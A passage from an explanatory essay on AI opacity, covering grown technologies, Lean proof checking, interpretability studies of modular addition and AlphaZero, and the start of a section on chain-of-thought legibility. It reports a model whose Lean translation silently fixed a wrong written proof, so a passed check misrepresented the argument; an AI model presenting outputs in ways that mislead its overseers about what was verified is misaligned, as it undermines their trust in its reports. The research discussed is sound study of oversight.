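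Plants are closer to Amodei's claim, because people shaped them. Farmers in Mexico, who knew nothing about genes, turned a wild grass with a few hard seeds into maize over thousands of years by saving seed from the plants they preferred. Like training a neural network, this process kept changes that improved the result without anyone knowing how those changes worked. In a footnote, Amodei lists other things that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies and the development of the brain. "Grown more than they are built" is therefore a fair description of AI models, but people have depended on grown technologies since agriculture began.

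Maize has also had a hidden weakness, comparable to the one the toaster sticker exploited. By 1970 most American hybrid maize shared a trait that saved seed companies the work of removing the plants' pollen-bearing tassels by hand. The trait also made the plants vulnerable to a strain of fungus, which destroyed about 15 percent of that year's crop. Biologists did not identify the protein responsible until the 1980s. But a farmer who has grown maize for twenty years has seen most of what it can do, while people constantly ask language models to do things that nobody has tested.

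Human experts are the third precedent. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people apply a double standard when they demand more transparency from machines than any human decision-maker could offer. Nobody can trace a diagnosis through the cells of a radiologist's brain. People also misjudge their own reasons. In a 1970s experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason.

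Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, reports that Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh accept that there is a double standard but think it is justified. Ross prefers to compare AI with a specialist. A patient cannot fully understand a doctor's reasoning without years of medical training, yet it is reasonable for the patient to defer to the doctor. The comparison fits the patient's position well, since an opaque program and an expert may be equally baffling to a patient. But a doctor can explain the diagnosis to a second doctor, who may disagree with it, while a deep network cannot explain its reasoning to another expert in this way.

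The argument from brains is stronger, because nobody can follow a brain's internals either. It shows that demanding complete transparency is unreasonable, but not that a person and a network with the same test score deserve the same confidence. People know a good deal about how other people go wrong. A sticker added to a picture can make an image classifier report a toaster, and no radiologist would misread a scan that way. Different radiologists also make different mistakes, so a second opinion may catch an error, whereas copies of one network tend to make the same mistakes.

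### Which differences survive

Four proposed differences between AI models and ordinary specialisation stand up to these comparisons to different degrees.

1. *Nobody understands the thing, rather than a few people.* This separates models from chips and encryption, but not from aspirin before 1971. It also describes the present state of research and could change. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, offers the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most of the individual units in even very large models.

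2. *No written design exists.* This is the most secure difference from other machines, though maize has no written design either. It would be an exaggeration to say that networks involve no human ideas. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, argues that any method of learning from data needs some theory or concepts to begin with, and AlphaFold's engineers built some biological principles into their network. In one respect a model is also easier to study than a plant or a brain. Researchers can read every number in it, change one, and run it again.

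3. *No one is answerable.* This does not survive as a general claim. A law can make a company liable for a system that it does not understand, and testers can vouch for a system within the range of their tests. A narrower version does survive, because nobody can vouch for a model in situations unlike any that people have tested, whereas the designer of a bridge can calculate what would happen under a load that it has never carried.

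4. *Each training run renews the opacity.* This is partly true. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, compare training to systems in which a small difference at the start can have large effects, such as a ball balanced on the ridge of a roof. The result of training depends on the starting weights and on the data, so an explanation of one model may not fit the next. But some knowledge carries over. Olah reports that every image network his team examined contained units that detect curves. Vane could spend years on aspirin because the molecule stayed the same, whereas AI companies often replace a model within months. If researchers need two years to understand a model that its makers use for six months, they will finish eighteen months after anyone has stopped using it.

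## Whether checking a result can stand in for understanding it

Many people think that users can rely on what an AI model made by checking it, even if the company replaced the model before anyone had explained how it worked. On this view, if engineers can establish that a bridge will stand, nobody has to follow how an AI came up with the design.

### Reliable machines and independent reasons

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) defends a view of this kind for computer simulations, called *computational reliabilism*. It holds that researchers can be justified in believing a simulation's results without surveying its steps, if the simulation is a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The paper borrows an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. If a reliable machine makes you a good espresso today, you can expect another tomorrow, but a good espresso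 from a bad machine is luck.

Someone still has to find out whether the machine is reliable. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence. The strongest is a pair of tests. *Verification* establishes that the program solves its equations correctly, and *validation* establishes that the equations describe the world well enough for the purpose. Another source is comparing simulations that work differently. One team simulated an influenza-like epidemic in Italy with two programs, one representing individual people and the other representing the populations of small map squares. If both predict the same peak, the peak is less likely to result from how either program was built. The other two sources are the method's track record and expert judgement, which is rather weak on its own.

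These tests have to be reliable too. A simulation that depends on random numbers is no use if the program that supplies them is faulty, so someone must test that program, and then check the test itself. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of tests ends.

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that scientists can often avoid relying on the opaque system. Philosophers distinguish the *context of discovery*, in which people come up with an idea, from the *context of justification*, in which they show that it is right. According to Duede, a network's opacity does no harm in the context of discovery if people justify the idea by other means.

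His main example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians describe a knot by its geometry and also by algebraic quantities, such as a whole number called the signature. Some suspected that the two were connected, but nobody knew how. Researchers trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They then found that the predictions depended most on three geometric quantities. The mathematicians used these to guess a formula. Their first guess was false, but they proved a corrected version, and the network does not appear in the proof.

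Mizrahi, in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, turns this into a rule that scientists should use opaque AI only for discovery. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, are more permissive. Astronomers make pictures of black holes with data from a few scattered radio telescopes, and many different pictures fit the same data. Doboszewski and Elder would let an opaque network produce some of the pictures, provided that other methods check the results independently.

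All these positions depend on someone having another way to check the answer. Duede accepts that opacity matters when people treat a network's output as a finding in itself or base high-stakes decisions on it.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

RSA encryption relies on factors being much harder to find than to check. To factor 39,888,977, you might have to try about 750 primes, but if someone tells you that the factors are 7,019 and 5,683, you can check the answer with one multiplication, whether they found it with algebra or a neural network.

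This works because the claim is that something exists, and the person making it can show you the thing. A claim that something does not exist is harder to check because there is nothing to show. To confirm that 5,683 has no factors other than 1 and itself, you have to rule out the 21 primes from 2 to 73. For a much larger number, trying every possible prime factor would be impractical.

A proof avoids this difficulty. Nobody can test every whole number, but a proof that no whole number breaks a rule is finite, so people can write it down and check it. Although the proof may have taken centuries to find, a computer can check it in time proportional to its length.

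### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could in theory do this by hand, but there are too many steps.

A Lean file contains a statement and a proof. For the theorem that two even numbers add up to an even number, the statement is that for any whole numbers *m* and *n*, there is a whole number *k* such that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2*k*. The proof can set *k* to *m* + *n* and use the rule that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), already proved in an earlier file. A small program called the *kernel* looks up the rule, substitutes the numbers and checks that the two sides match. If the proof had set *k* to *m* + *n* + 1, they would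 not match, and the kernel would reject the proof.

Lean's kernel checks a long proof step by step, without any information about what the theorem is for or why the proof works. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026 would take a person about sixteen years to read. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker went through it in under 28 minutes.

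Lean's kernel can have bugs. The Collatz conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that the kernel accepted. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. An independent checker had also accepted the proof, because the version used was a week old and had a different bug. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the fault.

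Lean now comes with a checker called con-leche, which has a proof that it cannot accept a falsehood. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the program and the proof, under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, points out that people still have to trust the consistency of ordinary set theory, which the proof assumes, and the compiler that turns con-leche into machine instructions, which might have bugs. A second version in another programming language makes it unlikely that a compiler bug would go unnoticed. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

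The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes theorems that Lean has checked, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman does not claim to know such a theorem is true before studying it and being personally convinced. The check also gives Friedman no idea why the theorem holds. But this authority is unusually open to challenge, because a sceptic can write a new checker and run it on the same proof. By December 2026, people had entered 36 checkers in a public comparison.

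### What the statement has to say

No proof checker can verify that the statement is the one people wanted. The blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if *n* is greater than 2. Buzzard's Lean version looks right but is false, because it allows 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

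People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If someone accidentally restricted the theorem to positive whole numbers less than 1, it would cover no numbers at all, and the kernel would still accept a very short proof of it.

The Riemann hypothesis is about a function called zeta, written ζ, which is closely connected with how the prime numbers are spread out. The inputs are numbers *s* with two parts, the first of which is the real part. Lean's statement has three conditions and a conclusion:

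1. ζ(*s*) is 0.
2. *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on.
3. *s* is not 1.

If all three hold, the real part of *s* is ½.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes each condition to test what it is for. Without the second condition, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) is 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½. The third condition is odder because it concerns ζ(1), which has no value in ordinary mathematics. Every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Lean gives ζ(1) a meaningless value of about −0.977.

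David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who describe the work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), left the third condition out of the first version they announced, and two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. If the meaningless value had been 0, the number 1 would have counted as a zero in the wrong place, and the statement would have been false for a reason that had nothing to do with primes. The value isn't 0, so the condition makes no difference.

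The formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, so experts had gone over it well before anyone proved it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the new proof proves exactly that statement.

Other statements are much harder to read. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. About 5,600 lines of AI-written code define the terms in the statement, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thought the best evidence that the definitions were right was that the proof had succeeded, since a wrong entry in the list would probably have made the theorem false. OpenAI had also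 released 290 results with Lean code. On Xena, Buzzard counted about 38 for which the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

### A checked proof and a different written one

People who want to follow a proof usually read a version in ordinary language. If an AI translates that version into Lean, the kernel checks only the translation.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. The model's Lean translation was a correct proof that used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that the translation had passed Lean's check might have concluded that the written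 proof was sound.

The same researchers then compared the long paper and the Lean proof that OpenAI had published for a famous result. OpenAI had announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up, meaning that some quantity grows without limit in a finite time. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function's derivatives (its rates of change, the rates of change of those, and so on) using four more levels of derivatives of another function. The corresponding result in the Lean proof is weaker because it uses five. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different limit on the effect of pressure by a different argument.

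Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean proof shows the theorem to be true, and they do not say that the paper is wrong. But a reader of the paper is following an argument that nobody has checked in Lean. They explain that the AI keeps revising its translation until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel accepts any valid proof of the theorem. If the written argument has a gap, this process pushes the AI to work around it.

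The Riemann proof avoided this mismatch because it came without a written version, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. People had only the statement to check.

### When nobody can write the full statement

Mathematicians may disagree about how to state a theorem in Lean, but they know what they want to prove. Nobody has a complete statement of what a new financial instrument, a medical policy or a law should do. People check a few effects they can measure and hope the others will be good too.

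In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. In 1989 a large trial of two of these drugs counted deaths rather than irregular heartbeats. Over an average of ten months, about 8 percent of patients given either drug died, compared with 3 percent of those given a placebo. Other harms take decades to appear. Doctors began prescribing the hormone DES to pregnant women in the 1940s, but researchers did not link it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters until 1971.

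People also change what they do in response to laws and contracts. England began to tax houses by their windows in 1696. An inspector could check a tax bill by counting windows, but many owners bricked theirs up to pay less, and the people inside lost light and air.

Suppose an AI designs a contract called rent cover. A tenant pays $20 a month for a year. The seller pays the tenant $300 in any month when the city's official rent index is more than 10 percent higher than a year earlier. A regulator has to decide whether to allow the contract.

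The regulator can check quite a lot. The seller could owe one tenant at most 12 × $300 = $3,600, so a seller who keeps $3,600 in cash for each contract can always pay. This limit holds for all 4,096 possible patterns of months with and without a payment, so the regulator doesn't have to check them one by one. Programmers could also prove that the payment software does what the contract says.

Past rents also help somewhat. If the index was above the line in 18 of the last 360 months, the average payment would have been $15 a month, so the $20 price looks reasonable. The regulator could then let 1,000 tenants try rent cover for a year and confirm that they were paid on time.

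Now suppose that the rent cover passes every check and most of the city's tenants buy it. Once rents have risen by more than 10 percent, it gives most tenants another $300 a month to spend. Landlords can then raise rents further without losing tenants, which keeps the index above the 10 percent line for longer. Tenants without cover pay the higher rents and receive no payout.

As the regulator proved, the seller can still pay, and the software still follows the contract. But the past rents came from a city without rent cover, and 1,000 tenants were too few to affect the market. Because most leases last a year, the harm might take two years to show, and economists might then disagree about whether rent cover caused it.

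The regulator could add a condition that the contract must not push up rents. This condition would express what people want, but nobody could prove from the contract alone that it would be met, because that depends on what landlords will do. A simulation would need assumptions about how landlords behave. In Durán and Formanek's terms, the regulator could verify the simulation but would have trouble validating it.

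Here it would help to understand the contract as well as check it. An official who could say what would change if most tenants had rent cover might foresee the trouble and limit sales to a small share of tenants. Rent cover is simple enough to reason about this way, but a contract with ten million clauses would not be. The official could ask a second AI to list everything that might go wrong, and people could investigate each item. But they could not be sure the list was complete, because nobody has a proof that no other danger exists.

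### Tests without a theory

Engineers have often relied on tests when they had no good theory. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines were pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the basic theory of heat engines. In 1901 the Wright brothers tested about 200 small wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel because the published figures for lift had proved unreliable. Doboszewski and Elder make a similar point about microscopes. They cite the philosopher Ian Hacking, whose best evidence for trusting microscopes was that ones based on quite different physics show the same tiny structures in a cell.

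It would be unreasonable to ban everything that works for reasons nobody can explain. But the engineers who developed steam engines and early aircraft learned from failures that were visible, fairly quick and confined to one place. A mine owner could watch a steam engine all day, and if it broke, other mines could carry on. The Wright brothers could test one wing after another in the same stream of air.

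A test can mislead engineers when its conditions differ from those of ordinary use. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Its makers had put a section of the cabin through more than 16,000 cycles of pressure to simulate repeated flights. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air after fewer than 1,300 flights each, and investigators found that the metal had cracked from fatigue. The makers had earlier subjected the test section to extra-high pressure to show that it was strong, and this had made it more resistant to fatigue than the aircraft that carried passengers.

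The history of engineering gives us good reason to introduce an AI's inventions slowly, limit their number and keep a way to withdraw them. This would catch many faults, but it would work less well for rent cover, because any trial big enough to show its effect on rents would also raise them.

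## Concepts found inside AI models, and attempts to teach them to people

Testing what an AI makes reveals little about the ideas behind it. Some researchers look for those ideas inside the model, and a few have tried to teach people what they found. They have succeeded most fully with a very small network that learned to add.

### Addition with waves

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. The network takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For example, 70 + 60 makes 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. The network saw only 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs in training. At first it memorised those and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it got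 nearly all the unseen pairs right too, so it must have found a method.

A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The network instead treated the numbers as points on a circle, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the "circle-wrapping trick". If the numbers from 0 to 112 are spaced equally around a circle, each step is 360 ÷ 113, or about 3.19 degrees. Then 70 is at 223.0 degrees and 60 is at 191.2 degrees, which add up to 414.2 degrees. Taking away a full turn, which is equivalent to subtracting 113, leaves 54.2 degrees, the position of 17.

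The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which give the point's horizontal and vertical position. (Both rise and fall in waves as the angle grows.) To combine two angles, it uses an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

For 70 and 60, this gives

(−0.73 × −0.98) − (−0.68 × −0.19) = 0.72 − 0.13 = 0.59

which is the cosine of 54.2 degrees. A similar identity gives the sine.

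The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the combined point. The right answer, 17, scores 1 because the angle is zero. But 18 is only 3.19 degrees away and scores 0.998, so a slight inaccuracy could make the network choose it. The trained network gets round this by using five circles at once, on which each step is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as long. On these circles 17 still scores 1 every time, for a total of 5, while 18 scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, for a total of about −2. (The real network gives some circles more weight than others.)

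Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made its predictions much worse, while removing everything except those five improved them. So people can now follow how the network adds. Its method uses trigonometry that is centuries old, though nobody designed the method and few people would think of adding 70 and 60 that way.

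Networks can also learn to multiply modulo a prime number, but for a while their method looked much harder to understand. Work from 2024 suggested that it needed every available frequency instead of a handful. Two years later, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that researchers had been looking for waves with the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power, which is 5. (The ordinary product is 12, which is 5 more than 7.) The network can therefore multiply numbers by adding their exponents on a circle, as before. Once the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent instead of by size, the confusing pattern became simple.

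### Human ideas in a machine that never saw a human game

Both of these networks did sums that people already knew how to do. DeepMind's program AlphaZero plays chess better than any human, and it learned only by playing against itself. Its network estimates who is winning and suggests moves, and a search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examines whether the network had anything in common with human thinking about chess. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, was a co-author. The study used a method called *probing*. Each layer of the network turns a position into 16,384 numbers. The researchers took up to 100,000 positions from human games and calculated the value of a familiar concept in each, such as how freely the pieces can move. They then looked for a simple formula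 that predicts this value from a small share of the layer's numbers, and tested the formula on positions that had not been used to fit it.

The formulas worked for many concepts, including whether the opponent threatens checkmate. They also predicted most of the variation in the overall score that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, gives to a position. Early in training, the network's numbers predicted concepts poorly, but many became predictable after about 32,000 of the million training steps. A second training run gave very similar results. Some concepts never became predictable, and a disproportionate number of those concerned pawns.

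Some of the mistakes also had a plausible explanation. In the 12 positions where the formula's estimate of White's advantage most exceeded Stockfish's, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish normally calculates such an exchange to the end before it evaluates the position, while AlphaZero's network may have to evaluate the position partway through the exchange.

A successful probe does not prove that the network uses the concept. As McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, the network may instead contain something that usually occurs alongside the concept. Probing also finds only the concepts people look for, so testing AlphaZero for a list of human concepts would not reveal any ideas that no player had thought of.

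### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Researchers had to search for unfamiliar ideas without a list of concepts to look for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) began with pairs of move sequences that AlphaZero had considered from the same position, one it preferred and one it rejected. They then looked for a quantity in the network's internal values that was consistently higher along the preferred sequence.

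Suppose the network described each position with only three numbers. Two positions on the preferred line give (2, 5, 1) and (3, 6, 1), and the matching positions on the rejected line give (2, 4, 3) and (4, 3, 2). Only the second number is higher on the preferred line both times. The candidate concept is then the list of weights (0, 1, 0), which picks out the second number. The real lists are thousands of numbers long, and the method favours lists in which most of the weights are zero.

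Many such candidates are useless because they describe ideas that every player knows or fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters.

The *teachability* filter used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. For each candidate concept, the researchers collected positions in which the concept seemed to guide AlphaZero's play. They looked for an earlier version that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on others. Training on a useful concept should help the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. For some concepts, brief training raised the student to a level that it would have needed between 10,000 and 250,000 further rounds of ordinary training to reach.

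The *novelty* filter compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. The researchers kept a concept if they could rebuild it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from the same number of patterns in human games. In an extreme version of the three-number example, suppose positions from human games differ only in the first two numbers, while positions from AlphaZero's games differ in all three. No combination of the human patterns could then produce a concept that depends on the third number.

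The teachability stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1 percent of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000. Most of the rejected candidates may have been worthless, but the teachability stage would also have rejected a real concept that was too hard to learn from a few examples. The search therefore can't show how many such concepts exist. The student was also a network of the same design as its teacher, so passing the test didn't guarantee that a person could learn the concept.

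Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried the puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

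| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

(The paper gives the last gain as 6 points, which would be right if the player had also faced 16 puzzles the second time.) Together the four went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

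In one puzzle, the grandmaster made a natural move, bringing White's bishop to e3. AlphaZero instead sent the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then withdrew it to e3. The purpose of this apparent waste of time becomes clear a few moves later, when White gives up the queen, which players usually value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six. White is better after this trade because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and would be losing if the pawn had not moved. Anyone who knows the rules can follow this plan once someone has explained why the pawn's position matters.

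The concept behind the puzzle also covers a position in which White makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what the two positions have in common. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, but nobody has stated the concept in a sentence that would let someone else apply it. The grandmasters may have acquired a feel for AlphaZero's style without being able to say what they had learned.

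The study also had no comparison group. The players might have done better on the second set because those puzzles were easier, or because they had learned to expect strange moves in general. Having a few other grandmasters study unrelated AlphaZero positions before the second set would have helped to rule out both explanations. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error (the typical size of chance variation in that average) of 0.12. This seems too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is still larger than chance would usually produce, but it comes from only four people. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

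I think the study makes it likely that the best human players can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas. It doesn't estimate how many they can't learn.

### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught with examples partly because they had no words for what they had found. One of them, Been Kim, later co-wrote *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), which argues that people should invent such words. The paper points out that chess players discuss one another's games with words such as "fork" and "pin", which they developed through long experience together. People have no such shared experience with a machine. If researchers find something in a model that resembles sentiment and label it "sentiment", they may stop noticing how it differs from the human idea.

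A language model represents each word by a list of numbers. The researchers add a made-up word with its own list, then show the model many requests that contain the word, such as "Give me a ___ answer", along with the kind of answer they want. Training adjusts only the new word's numbers until the model responds to the word with answers of that kind.

In one experiment, researchers tried to capture in a new word what Google's small model Gemma rates as a good answer. They had Gemma rate its own answers, then trained the word on the difference between the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. Gemma gave an enthusiastic recipe when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" the new word, but refused when asked for one that was "extremely not" the new word, saying that hazardous ingredients could cause harm. The researchers learned something about how Gemma rates answers from this, since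 refusals were often among its lowest-rated. But the effect on the ratings was small, an average of 3.8 out of 5 compared with 3.2.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. On average, using the new word in a prompt moved Gemma 92 percent of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples. They then asked Gemma what each word meant, had a larger model condense its description, and tested that description in place of the word. The descriptions moved Gemma 83 percent of the way on average, compared with 39 percent for the best single-word synonyms, so models can sometimes explain such words in ordinary English.

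Some of the synonyms made no sense to people. For a word that meant "in a single sentence", Gemma produced the synonym "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. For Gemini, a larger Google model, the median length fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*.

However, people had chosen all seven concepts and could already name them. A harder test used answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. A person could not easily recognise such answers by reading them. Gemma produced them 67 percent of the time when given the new word, compared with 28 percent when given five examples instead. So people can use a word to get a result without knowing what distinguishes it.

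Hewitt and colleagues accept that naming a concept is not the same as understanding it, and that people might be able to describe any machine concept in existing words if the description could be long enough. But they argue that such descriptions would be too clumsy to use, as if you had to define a house every time you wanted to mention one. New words could therefore make some concepts practical to use, but they would not help with a concept that people could not grasp even from the long description. Models also have trouble with new words. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites experiments by Zheng and colleagues in which replacing one word with a recent coinage of nearly the same meaning almost halved the quality of machine translation.

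### How much of a large model researchers can explain

All these studies examine only a few concepts within a model. Even in the network that only did addition, 79 of the 512 units in the main layer did not closely fit the formula that Nanda and colleagues had found. This hardly mattered, because what they had failed to explain was mostly noise, and the network did better when they kept only the part of its output that the explanation predicted.

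The unexplained part of a large language model matters much more. Researchers often try to rewrite the numbers in a layer as a combination of a few *features* from a very long list, hoping that each feature stands for something recognisable, such as a city or a programming error. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI did this for GPT-4 with a list of 16 million features. The features left out something that GPT-4 uses, because when the researchers ran the model on the rewritten numbers, it did only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

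In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic went further and tried to trace *circuits*, the chains of features that lead from a prompt to an answer. They replaced part of a small model with a more readable substitute, which chose the same next word as the original about half the time. They also applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and gained a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the method showed only a small part of what the model had computed. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take several hours. At three hours per prompt, a hundred researchers could analyse about 270 prompts in an eight-hour day, while people send language models billions of prompts a day.

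Those models are now old, and Cammarata's more hopeful working hypothesis is that most individual units in very large models are understandable. But people could know what every unit responds to without knowing how thousands of them combine to produce one answer. The share of a model that researchers can explain may also be a poor guide to how safe the model is to rely on. The network that sorted cancer images used information left in them by mistake. An explanation of everything except that shortcut would have been nearly complete, but it would have left out what a radiologist needed to know.

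### Whether different systems arrive at the same concepts

Researchers would have an easier job if brains and networks tended to form the same concepts. John Wentworth, an independent AI researcher, proposed in 2021 that they do, which he called the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. For example, a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but their effect on the other side of the room depends almost entirely on two summaries of their movements, temperature and pressure. Under this hypothesis, any system that learns to predict the world efficiently will come to use summaries like these.

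In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. They argued that AI models trained on different kinds of data are becoming more alike because they are all modelling the same world. To test this, they gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then checked whether both kinds of model treated the same items as similar. For each captioned picture, they compared its ten nearest neighbours in the two models, so two shared neighbours gave a score of 0.2. Better language models tended to match the vision models more closely. But the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that meant weak agreement or strong agreement with a lot of noise.

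AlphaZero is better evidence than a language model that machines can arrive at human concepts, because it had no human games to copy. A language model may share our concepts because people wrote the text it learned from. The small networks also offer some support. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) describes a network with a different design from the one Nanda and colleagues studied, a recurrent one, that also learned to add on circles. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the idea to other mathematical operations.

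The details vary between networks, however. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it uses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single algorithm behind the different solutions, but mentions earlier work in which changing the training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms. So a researcher who understands one network may still have to work out much of another, even if both use the same general method.

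Chess also provides evidence that AI concepts do not converge with human ones. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper ones, which they describe as drifting towards "alien representations". The fall may have a less dramatic explanation. McGrath and colleagues saw a similar fall for some concepts in AlphaZero, and suggested that the later layers may no longer use the information or may store it in a form that a simple formula cannot detect.

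Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines become better than people at more tasks. This is plausible, since a superhuman player must encode knowledge that its human opponents lack. But this argument shows only that people will be behind, and grandmasters can sometimes narrow the gap, at least by solving a few more puzzles.

Even if machines come to share concepts with one another, people may not share them. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemini for "a lack answer", using a word they had found through Gemma, it gave a short answer. No English speaker would have guessed that "lack" meant short. Both models come from Google, so they may agree more because of how the company trains them than because of the structure of the world.

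## Whether models' written reasoning and explanations can be followed

Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can learn something about how a model reaches its answers without looking inside it. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares it to the working a person jots down during a hard maths problem.

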